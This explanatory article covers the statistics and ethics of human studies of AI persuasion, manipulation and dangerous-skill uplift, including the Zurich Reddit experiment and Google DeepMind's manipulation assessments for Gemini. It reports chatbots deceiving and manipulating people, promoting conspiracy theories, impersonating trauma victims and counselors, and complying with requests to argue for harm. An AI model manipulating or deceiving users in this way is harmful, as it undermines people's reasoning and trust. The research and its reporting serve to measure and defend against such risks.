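Researchers can detect this harm fairly easily if they know who is at risk. The chatbot's effect differs by 20 points between the two kinds of user, and a trial with about 550 people in total would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting the 1-point average effect would take nearly 20,000. But the researchers must have recorded the right trait, such as a history of depression, before the trial began. Otherwise the only sign of the harm would be slightly more varied scores in the chatbot group, with a standard deviation of about 25.7 instead of 25, and that difference is too small to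 notice.

#### Why subgroup differences take so many people

Most differences between subgroups are much smaller than this. In a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why they are hard to detect. An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as the effect on women minus the effect on men.

If a study splits *N* people evenly between treatment and control, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The difference between the effects on women and men has a standard error twice as large, 4σ/√N, because each effect is estimated from only half the people and subtracting one from the other combines their chance errors. If that difference is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Because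 the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the difference as reliably as the average effect.

The multiplier depends on how uneven the effect is. The table continues the example of a 2-point average effect with a standard deviation of 25 and no first rating.

| Effect on men | Effect on women | People needed to detect the difference | Compared with the average effect |
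|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 78,500 | 16 times |
| 1 | 3 | 19,600 | 4 times |
| 0 | 4 | 4,900 | The same |
| −2 | 6 | 1,230 | A quarter |

Published recommendations differ because they assume interactions of different sizes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends about four times the sample for testing an interaction, which is right if the difference between subgroups is as large as the average effect. Gelman's figure assumes a difference half that size. In a 2023 sequel to the post, he calls that assumption a reasonable starting point and gives the cases in which the multiplier falls to 4 or 1. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, a paper for psychologists, sorts interactions into 12 types because the required sample depends on whether an effect weakens, disappears or reverses in one group.

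The most worrying pattern in the table for safety, in which an AI system helps one group and harms another, is also the easiest to detect. But all four rows assume groups of equal size. If one group is only 10% of the sample, the study needs 2.8 times as many participants as the table gives.

#### A common mistake about subgroups

The right way to test whether an effect differs between two subgroups is to compare the two effects directly. Researchers often test each subgroup separately instead and conclude that an effect exists in one but not in the other. According to the methods blog Data Colada, many reported interaction effects may rest on this error. If a chatbot moves men by 5 points and women by 3, each with a standard error of 2, the effect on men is significant and the effect on women isn't. But the difference between them is 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so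 it could easily be due to chance.

### Fourteen moderators and two that survived

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers test 14 traits and none matters, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, assuming the tests are independent. A study that tests 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups makes 48 comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three significant results on average.

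The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 14 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. This prevents most false alarms but also misses more real effects. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / 14, which is 0.0036 for the smallest and 0.0071 for the second. It is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of reported findings.

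Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to test whether the AI's lead over human persuaders varied with any of 14 characteristics of the people it talked with, and found evidence that it varied with two of them.

| Characteristic, measured beforehand | AI's lead, lower quarter point | AI's lead, upper quarter point |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the policy | 8.7 pp | 3.7 pp |
| Knowledge of the issue | 7.0 pp | 5.4 pp |

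Both p-values were below 0.001, so both results would also have remained significant under the stricter correction. The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to change their views, which may explain part of the gap in the first row. The second row doesn't prove that teaching people about an issue would protect them, because nobody can randomly assign how much a participant knows, and people who know more about politics also differ in age, education and interest.

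The other 12 characteristics may matter too. The gap for knowledge was only 1.6 points, and establishing it took more than 11,000 conversations, so a smaller gap for another characteristic could have gone undetected.

The researchers also divided participants into 49 subgroups, such as age bands, and found a significant AI lead in 45 of them. The AI may still have led in the other four, because some groups, especially small ones, will miss the threshold for significance by chance even when the lead is the same everywhere. The result is good evidence that the lead is widespread but much weaker evidence of where it is largest.

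Multiple testing also affects the laboratory trial. Besides the main outcome, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, once for everyone and once for the 128 people who attended regularly. One of the eight results was significant. Among regular attenders, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would require a p-value of about 0.006. Restricting the analysis to regular attenders also weakens the random assignment, because access to AI may have influenced who kept coming. For all 153 participants, the p-value for this task was 0.059. In their discussion, Hong and colleagues say that AI access improved performance on this task, but these results don't establish that.

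### Results grouped by persuader or topic

Conversations with the same persuader resemble one another, so 1,000 conversations hold less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. With *m* conversations per persuader and a correlation of ρ between them, the usual adjustment is:

effective number = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The elite debaters held 1,030 conversations, about 18 each. If results from the same debater correlated at 0.05, those conversations would provide about as much information as 560 independent ones. Similarly, results from 19 canvassers provide limited information about canvassers in general, however many people each one talks with.

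The number of topics also limits precision. The AI's lead was significant on all 10 policy issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. That range exaggerates how much the issues really differ, because chance spreads the estimates further apart. If the true lead varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 10 issues has a standard error of 2 / √10 = 0.6 points as an estimate for policy issues in general. Adding issues would reduce that error, but recruiting more participants would not.

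#### Pooled estimates

A hierarchical model, also called partial pooling, corrects for that extra spread. It moves each group's result toward the overall average, and it moves the noisiest results furthest:

pooled estimate = average + w × (group's own result − average)

w = true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + squared standard error)

Suppose human persuaders move people by 8 points on average, their true skill varies with a standard deviation of 2, and one persuader's conversations show an effect of 18 points with a standard error of 4. The weight on that persuader's own result, *w*, is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. The pooled estimate is therefore 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 points, which means most of the persuader's apparent advantage over the average was probably due to chance.

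Hackenburg and colleagues needed such a model because the random laypeople held only about eight conversations each. The model produced 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness, with separate estimates for debaters before and after coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. When the researchers repeated the analysis without pooling, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

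Pooling makes a truly exceptional person with few conversations look ordinary. The researchers estimate a chance below 0.1% that a new persuader of any type would beat the AI's average. That estimate assumes that skill follows a bell curve. The data showed no measurable spread in skill among the elite debaters, so the researchers used a value from the other groups. The estimate is a reasonable summary of the people they tested, but it could miss a few rare talents.

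Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 comes from the same kind of model, which treats the five laboratory tasks as examples of a wider class. The estimate's interval is wide partly because five tasks provide little information about how much tasks differ.

### Why small significant studies exaggerate

A small study can find a small effect only by overestimating it. Suppose the true effect is 2 points, the standard deviation is 25, and each group has 100 people. The standard error is 3.5 points, so a result must exceed 6.9 points in either direction to be significant. About 9% of such studies will reach significance, and all of them will report an effect at least about 3.5 times the true size. About one in 15 of the significant results will be in the wrong direction.

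Subgroup findings are especially unreliable. Gelman shows that a study with 80% power for its average effect has only 10% power for an interaction (a difference in effect between subgroups) half that size, and that the statistically significant estimates of such an interaction are, on average, more than three times too large. Researchers who search for subgroups only after the main result disappoints them are therefore likely to publish a difference that is exaggerated or doesn't exist.

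Replications fit this pattern. The guidelines cite social and behavioral research in which repeated studies typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. Some of that shrinkage has other causes, such as selective reporting, but a dramatic effect in a study of 60 people will probably be smaller in the next study.

### Should small uplift studies use significance tests at all?

The guidelines' 0.005 threshold for new causal claims is meant to address these problems. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Strictness matters, according to the guidelines, because early studies set precedents in a young field where researchers have many ways to analyze their data.

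The case for a strict significance threshold depends on what share of the tested ideas are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, 100 of them true, in studies with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold.

| Threshold | True effects found | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.005, same sample | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.005, 70% more people | 80 | 4.5 | 5% |

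The stricter threshold makes published findings much more trustworthy, but unless researchers recruit more participants, they will miss half of the true effects instead of a fifth. That may be a good trade when a study tests whether a chatbot improves learning, but when it tests whether a model makes dangerous work easier, missing a true effect could do far more harm than a false alarm.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach for studies of this kind. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, they asked ten employees without laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people in the ChatGPT group completed the three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet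 group. Within two attempts, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had completed it.

If ChatGPT made no difference, its group would still have a first-attempt lead at least that large about a quarter of the time by chance. No result from ten people could have satisfied the guidelines. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the standard two-sided test would have given a p-value of 0.008.

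Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal tests don't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record what goes wrong at each stage and give observations of participants as much weight as the numbers. In their own preparatory work, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error. The error led the researchers to suggest that models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment, as a possible safeguard.

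Observation alone can't measure uplift, because watching someone struggle with bad advice doesn't show how she would have done without it. The Los Alamos comparison is also hard to interpret because experts helped participants in both groups when they got stuck.

The researchers' advice on sample size is less convincing. They suggest a treatment group of about 1 / (chance that an attacker gives up after a failure), which is 100 people if that chance is 1%. They reason that a study of this size could detect uplift that succeeds 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence and a novice's success rate are different quantities. Also, if 1% of people succeed, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no successes, and it would take about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

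Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise the AI has little room to help. That works well if the AI raises success from zero to 40%, but hardly anyone in either group succeeded in Hong and colleagues' trial, which shows the risk of using such hard tasks. A better safeguard, also suggested by Romero-Severson and colleagues, is to split the procedure into separate parts that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. Each participant then provides several results instead of a single pass or fail.

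The two positions overlap. The guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect comes about, and Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are more informative and want a few big ones, perhaps run by a consortium. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The two sides still disagree about whether the numbers from a small study can support a claim about cause and effect. The guidelines are right on this point, because the Los Alamos results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

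Neither approach covers how a developer should treat a result that isn't statistically significant. In the Amazon framework, Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A smaller study of the same model is less likely to find material uplift under this rule, so a developer could make its model look safer by recruiting fewer people. Requiring the developer to show that the interval excludes a dangerous amount of uplift would reverse that incentive. The models in the 153-person trial would not have passed this test if a doubling of novices' success counted as dangerous.

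## How far may a study go in inducing harm?

The harms people fear most from AI systems include suicide, financial ruin and recruitment into violent groups. Researchers may not deliberately cause any of these, so they have to cause something milder and use the results as evidence about the real harm. Most steps they take to protect participants weaken that evidence.

### What the ethics rules require

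American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report gives three principles:

- *Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide.
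- *Beneficence* means not harming participants, and making a study's possible benefits as large and its risks as small as possible.
- *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers don't choose people merely because they are easy to recruit or to manipulate.

An ethics board reviews a study before it begins. It checks that the expected knowledge justifies the risks, that participants give informed consent, and that vulnerable people get extra protection. Consent causes the most trouble in studies of manipulation, because a participant who knows exactly what the AI is trying to do may react differently. Boards sometimes let researchers hide a study's purpose until the end or, more rarely, do without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions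 for doing without it:

1. The study carries only the kind of risk that people face in daily life.
2. No other method could answer the question.
3. The knowledge seems worth the loss of consent.
4. As soon as possible, the researchers tell participants what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data.

Hurst adds that researchers who study a community, such as a school, also need permission from whoever is responsible for it.

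Romero-Severson and colleagues note that American researchers may not need formal review by a board if their work has no federal funding, though they recommend seeking it anyway. This matters because AI companies fund much of their own research. An internal board chaired by independent academics supervised Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Facebook, by contrast, drew criticism in 2014 for secretly altering thousands of users' news feeds to see how their friends' posts affected their moods.

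### Substitutes for real harm

#### Invented products and charities

In Google DeepMind's experiments, participants believed that they were testing a new investment or health platform, or that local civic groups were partners in the study. The funds, supplements and groups didn't exist, so nobody could lose savings or take a harmful pill. The researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window to keep them from discovering that the civic groups were fake. This also kept participants from looking things up, which is an ordinary defense against manipulation. Invented products also have no reputation, so a participant has less reason to resist the AI's advice than someone who already trusts a particular bank.

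*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes outcome harm, such as a bad investment, from process harm, which manipulation always causes because even failed manipulation undermines a person's reasoning. By that definition, the researchers' own experiments caused harm, since they instructed a model to manipulate thousands of people. Yet they cite the Belmont Report's commission for the view that inducing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible. Their position is consistent only if a few minutes of process harm, followed by a full explanation, is minor enough to accept, and most ethics boards would probably agree that it is.

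The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause "significant harm" or are likely to. To protect participants, the researchers deliberately measured smaller effects, so their results can't show directly whether a system would break that rule.

#### Hypothetical choices and small stakes

Sabour and colleagues had their 233 participants choose on behalf of an invented person, so participants didn't have to reveal anything about their own lives. The study used common dilemmas instead of traumatic ones. A real user in distress would give a manipulative chatbot much more to exploit.

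People lose no money in hypothetical choices, so some researchers let participants lose small amounts of real money. Google DeepMind's British participants could give up a £3 bonus or invest a £1 bonus. But someone who would risk £1 on a chatbot's advice might refuse to risk £10,000, and a study with small stakes can't show how many people would refuse.

#### Harmless stand-in tasks

Studies of dangerous skills replace the dangerous product with a safe one. In a study at Los Alamos, novices had to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, because the steps resemble ones an attacker might need. Romero-Severson and colleagues want such a task to use no hazardous materials and to carry no risk that a likely mistake could create any. They rank safety above the task's resemblance to a real attack. Researchers therefore have to assume that help with the safe task would carry over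 to the dangerous one. That assumption may be wrong if the dangerous task has an additional difficult step or if the model refuses to discuss it.

#### Screening out people at risk

Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users have such a condition, and that manipulation pushes 60% of them and 20% of everyone else into a harmful choice. A study that excludes the 5% will report a rate of 20%, close to the true average of 22%, but it will not show that the people it excluded face three times the risk of everyone else.

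There is a hint of this in the results. Among the people who passed the screening, those with lower self-esteem switched to harmful options more often in the financial problems. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested many traits and the p-value was 0.03.

#### Stopping rules

In a long study, researchers can decide beforehand to stop if participants seem to be suffering. One well-known rule from medical trials is to stop early only if the difference between groups is at least three standard errors, so that trials rarely stop because of chance. Suppose researchers check distress scores when each group has 250 people, and the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Three standard errors of the difference is 6.7 points. If a chatbot really raises distress by 3 points, the researchers will stop the trial at this check only about 5% of the time.

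A stopping rule that is easier to trigger would protect participants better but would also stop more harmless studies. Stopping a study early also keeps researchers from learning how bad the harm would have become. If each participant has only a single 10-minute conversation, a rule based on group data cannot protect people already enrolled, because they finish before anyone can examine the data. Researchers can still end an individual conversation if the participant becomes upset.

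#### Pushing beliefs only toward accuracy

When Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy theories about the Trump and Kirk shootings, their chatbot argued only against the theories, so any participants it persuaded left with more accurate beliefs. But we can't learn from such a study whether an AI could spread a conspiracy theory as easily as it refutes one, because true claims may be easier to defend.

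### Arguing for conspiracy theories, then correcting them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) deliberately used AI systems to mislead people. Their four experiments included 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued either for or against their theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

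| Model | Belief after AI argued for the theory | Belief after AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The figures show the change in people's ratings between the start and end of the conversation. The experiments had no neutral group that chatted about something unrelated, because such chats had hardly changed ratings in earlier work. Except when GPT-4o had to be accurate, the AI was about as good at creating false beliefs as at reducing them. In the first experiment, 7% of the people whose chatbot argued for the theory moved at least 40 points toward it, while 16% of those whose chatbot argued against it moved at least 40 points away.

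By contrast, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers had told it to argue in favor, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

#### Did the correction work?

After the misleading conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. In the second, average belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

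This is encouraging, but the researchers measured belief only immediately after the correction. If the correction fades faster than the false belief, the belief could return. Suppose 80% of the 13.6-point rise remains after a month, but only half of the 19.2-point correction does. Participants would then be 10.9 − 9.6 = 1.3 points above their starting level. The drop may also partly reflect a wish to give the answer the researchers expect, since people who have just read that a chatbot misled them know what that answer is.

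The correction may also have missed some of the harm. In exploratory analyses, the misleading conversations increased belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed, but participants rated only the original theory after the correction. The corrections also targeted false claims, but an AI can mislead with true claims by leaving out context. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, only 5.9% of its claims supporting the theories were clearly false, yet belief still rose by 4.6 points. A debriefing after that kind of conversation has to correct the overall impression as well as individual claims.

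Participants in an online study can close the browser at any time, including right after the misleading conversation, and so miss the debriefing. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending the correction to everyone who started the study.

#### Why participants wrote mock posts

The researchers also wanted to know whether people would spread the theories. They considered it unethical to get anyone to publish conspiracy content, so in the fourth experiment they asked participants to write an imaginary social media post and rate how likely they would be to share it.

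The share of people who would publicly support a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for a theory, the share rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing doubtful claims than about believing them, perhaps because sharing can hurt their reputation. The substitute measure makes this hard to confirm, since people may also want to look responsible in front of researchers.

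### The Reddit experiment

Participants in these conspiracy experiments had agreed to take part, knew they were talking with an AI, and had read on the consent form that some information might be inaccurate. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of Reddit's *Change My View* forum without asking for their consent, telling them they were talking with an AI, or warning them that some information might be inaccurate. The team's accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments over four months, according to The Decoder.

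Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team also had a language model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In instructions published by 404 Media, the team falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

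#### The objections

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told users about it in April 2025. Their rules banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments. They told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and that this team had manipulated members instead of just observing them. According to Search Engine Journal, they also said that the ethics committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalized arguments without another review.

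Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum itself, which depends on members trusting that they are debating people. Individual debriefing can't repair a loss of that trust, because the loss also affects users who never saw one of the comments.

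Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the study's scientific quality was doubtful and that "bad science is bad ethics." Unreliable findings can't justify a study's risks. The team's most striking claim, that AI was far more persuasive than people, didn't come from a randomized comparison.

#### The defense and the university's response

The researchers argued that they couldn't have run the study without hiding the AI from users. They pointed out that people come to this forum to have their views challenged, and that a team member had checked every comment for harmful content. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes them as saying the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, partly because the findings could help online communities defend themselves against malicious users of AI. They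 later apologized.

The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that the project's insights were too important to suppress, and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. After protests grew, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that its ethics committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

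The committee had seen the problem and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't legally binding. The university told Swissinfo that it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Review offers little protection if researchers can ignore it, or if nobody supervises a study after its lead researcher leaves.

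The experiment fails Hurst's conditions. She thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably put it outside the low-risk category, since people don't usually share traumatic events in everyday life. The study might have had to be kept secret from users, but not from the moderators, because a moderator can approve a study without revealing which comments belong to it. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a chance for users to withdraw their data. She admits that she might not have foreseen the false identities if she had been on an ethics committee.

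### Does a warning shrink the effect?

The Zurich team's argument that disclosure would have ruined the study assumes that people respond differently when they know about the AI and its aims. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested something close to this assumption in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a chatbot tried to change each participant's political views, a random group read a short warning that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

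| Experiment | Warning | Change in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, GPT-4.1 (1,992 people) | General | −1.8 (interval −2.9 to −0.7) |
| 15 political topics, Grok 4.5 (1,216 people) | General | −3.2 (interval −6.5 to 0.0) |
| The same | General, plus the side the AI would argue for | −3.5 (interval −6.9 to −0.1) |

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48% overall (interval 37% to 60%). They calculated a percentage for each topic and type of argument, then averaged the percentages. When they averaged in points instead, the warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning, although the 8.4 is very imprecise (interval 0.5 to 16.3). The evidence that a warning weakens political persuasion is good, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the narrow interval around 48% suggests.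 The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The result seems to conflict with *Just the facts*, in which telling people the AI's goal did not substantially weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. But that experiment could have missed a moderate reduction, and the messages differed. People in *Just the facts* learned that the AI would try to change their minds, while Orchinik and Rand's participants also learned that its information might be one-sided. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, naming the AI's side made no detectable difference, so doubt about the information may matter more than knowing the AI's goal. Nobody has yet compared the two messages directly.

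#### What this means for consent

If a warning halves persuasion, a study with full disclosure will underestimate the effect of a secretly persuasive chatbot, and will need about four times as many participants to detect the smaller effect. However, the smaller estimate is the right one for a chatbot whose users do see a warning.

A vague consent form is a compromise, but it can also act as a weak warning. Participants in Costello and colleagues' study had read that some information might be inaccurate, so the AI might have misled them even more without that sentence. Researchers can measure the warning's effect by randomly varying how much the consent form reveals, as long as even the vaguest version says participants may be misled and promises an explanation afterwards.

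The findings also support showing such warnings to ordinary users, especially since the warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI. But a warning might also make people doubt accurate information. If it halved the effect of a chatbot that refutes conspiracy theories, some people would miss a useful correction. Orchinik and Rand leave this question to future work.

### Does caution leave the public exposed?

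Refusing to run a study doesn't protect anyone from a product that is already on sale. When Costello and colleagues tested the standard version of GPT-4o, it tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, and its safeguards had no detectable effect on how much it changed people's beliefs. Instructing the model to be accurate removed roughly two-thirds of the harmful effect. A few hundred people in each experiment temporarily held a stronger false belief, and developers learned of a simple way to protect many more. Sabour and colleagues similarly argue for their own work that the duty to reveal these psychological risks outweighs concern that others might misuse the findings.

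The opposing argument is that, without a limit, public benefit could justify almost any harm. Participants bear the risk while others get most of the benefit, so under the Belmont principles researchers can't justify a study just by weighing total benefit against total risk. Publication also carries risks. Sabour and colleagues released the prompts that made their chatbots manipulative, reasoning that a hidden goal alone works about as well as elaborate tactics. Researchers can answer some useful questions without participants, such as whether a model will produce content promoting a conspiracy theory when asked.

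In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich team's conduct in the Reddit experiment plainly unethical, but they still defend experiments that researchers run openly. Inducing a mild false belief seems acceptable if participants have agreed that they may be misled, and if the researchers correct the belief the same day and check later that the correction lasted. The conspiracy experiments met the first two conditions. The Reddit experiment didn't meet the first, and a need for realism doesn't justify that.

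When debriefing can't undo a harm, researchers can randomize who gets a protection instead of who is exposed to a danger. Suppose a developer plans to add a feature that directs users in crisis to a helpline but doesn't know whether it works. The developer could introduce the feature for a random half of consenting users first and compare the two groups, without making anyone less safe than before. Because crises are rare, the study would need tens of thousands of people, which is difficult for a university but not for a company with millions of users. The developer would have to end the comparison and give everyone the feature as soon as the benefit was clear.

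## Should these studies decide whether a model is released?

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 after a study of how well the model could manipulate people. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company went from the study to the decision to release. Few developers have published anything comparable for manipulation.

### From a threat to a decision

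To base a release decision on a human study, a developer needs five things:

1. a threat model, which describes who could do harm with the model and how
2. a threshold, the capability at which that harm becomes serious enough to require action
3. an earlier warning threshold, which leaves time to act
4. a result from the study
5. a judgment about what the result means for release

Google DeepMind's threat model for manipulation is that someone misuses a persuasive model to change what people believe and do. The company's experts chose the high-risk subjects in which severe harm seemed most likely. They count only the outcomes of manipulation, such as financial, physical or political damage, and not the harm to a person's reasoning.

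Google DeepMind added a *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. A model reaches the one for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this would reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company already had new tests with human participants when it announced the level.

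Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the same wording and still marks the level as exploratory. It raises the recommended security level for such a model from 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Neither version gives a numerical threshold for "substantially" or "severe".

The company's warning threshold, which it calls an alert threshold, is supposed to be slightly below the critical level, so that a model crosses it before a later model can reach the critical level unnoticed between two full assessments.

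For the study, the company recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use, and the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in participants' opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both outperformed the flashcards on most measures. The two models didn't differ significantly, and the results were not close to the alert threshold. The company published its 10,101-person study separately, four months later.

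Under the framework's rules, a model that reaches no critical level poses an acceptable risk, so the company could release it.

#### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Crossing a threshold doesn't rule out release. In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. The company then tested it on 13 harder challenges, which simulated complete attacks. The model solved none of them from start to finish, so the company concluded that it was below the critical level and released it with safeguards.

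The company can still release a model that reaches a critical level if it judges that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider how widely it will offer the model, how often people have misused similar ones, and whether competitors already sell something equally capable with weaker safeguards. Under this system, a human study can therefore force the company to justify its safeguards, but it can't stop a release by itself.

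### How much the Gemini 3 Pro study could detect

Kowal and colleagues object that this study was too small, and a rough calculation supports their objection. The report doesn't give the number of people who talked with each model. If the 421 were divided evenly between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, there were about 210 for each. Suppose the older model changes the minds of 50% of people. The newer model would then have to change the minds of about 64% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 421 people talked with each model, that figure would be about 60%. Either way, the study could easily have missed a gain of 5 percentage points.

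The comparison with the flashcards is more reliable because the difference is large. But the company hasn't published its alert threshold, so nobody outside it can tell how far below the threshold the results were.

The company also ran a test that looked only at the models' outputs. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to manipulate. The company gave this result less weight because the critical level concerns what a model can achieve. That choice is consistent with the finding that manipulative language doesn't reliably predict how many people change their minds. However, it also allows a new version to pass even if it uses such language more often than the previous one.

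Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. But Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request to argue for harmful acts. The two groups requested different things, and neither measured the effect on people.

### Results for later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the manipulation result in one sentence. The largest odds ratio for belief change relative to the non-AI baseline was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and the model stayed below the alert threshold. If 35% of people change their minds after reading flashcards, an odds ratio of 3.6 means about 66% do after talking with the model.

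The card doesn't give the number of participants or state whether the company recruited new ones. Cards for two smaller models refer to the assessment of a larger model.

| Model | Date of card | Basis for the safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 610 participants, in a study that also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | The assessment of Gemini 3 Pro |
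| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own assessment, with no number of participants |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | The assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refer back to a larger model's results. Relying on those results is reasonable if the smaller model is less capable in every relevant way. But a smaller model could be more persuasive if, for instance, its developer had trained it to be more engaging.

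Two equal odds ratios are weaker evidence of "no change" than they appear. With about 200 people in each group, an estimate of 3.6 would have a 95% interval from roughly 2.4 to 5.4, so the two models could differ a good deal. Even if the largest of several ratios stayed the same, the others may have risen. The critical level also covers both beliefs and behavior, while the card's one number is for beliefs.

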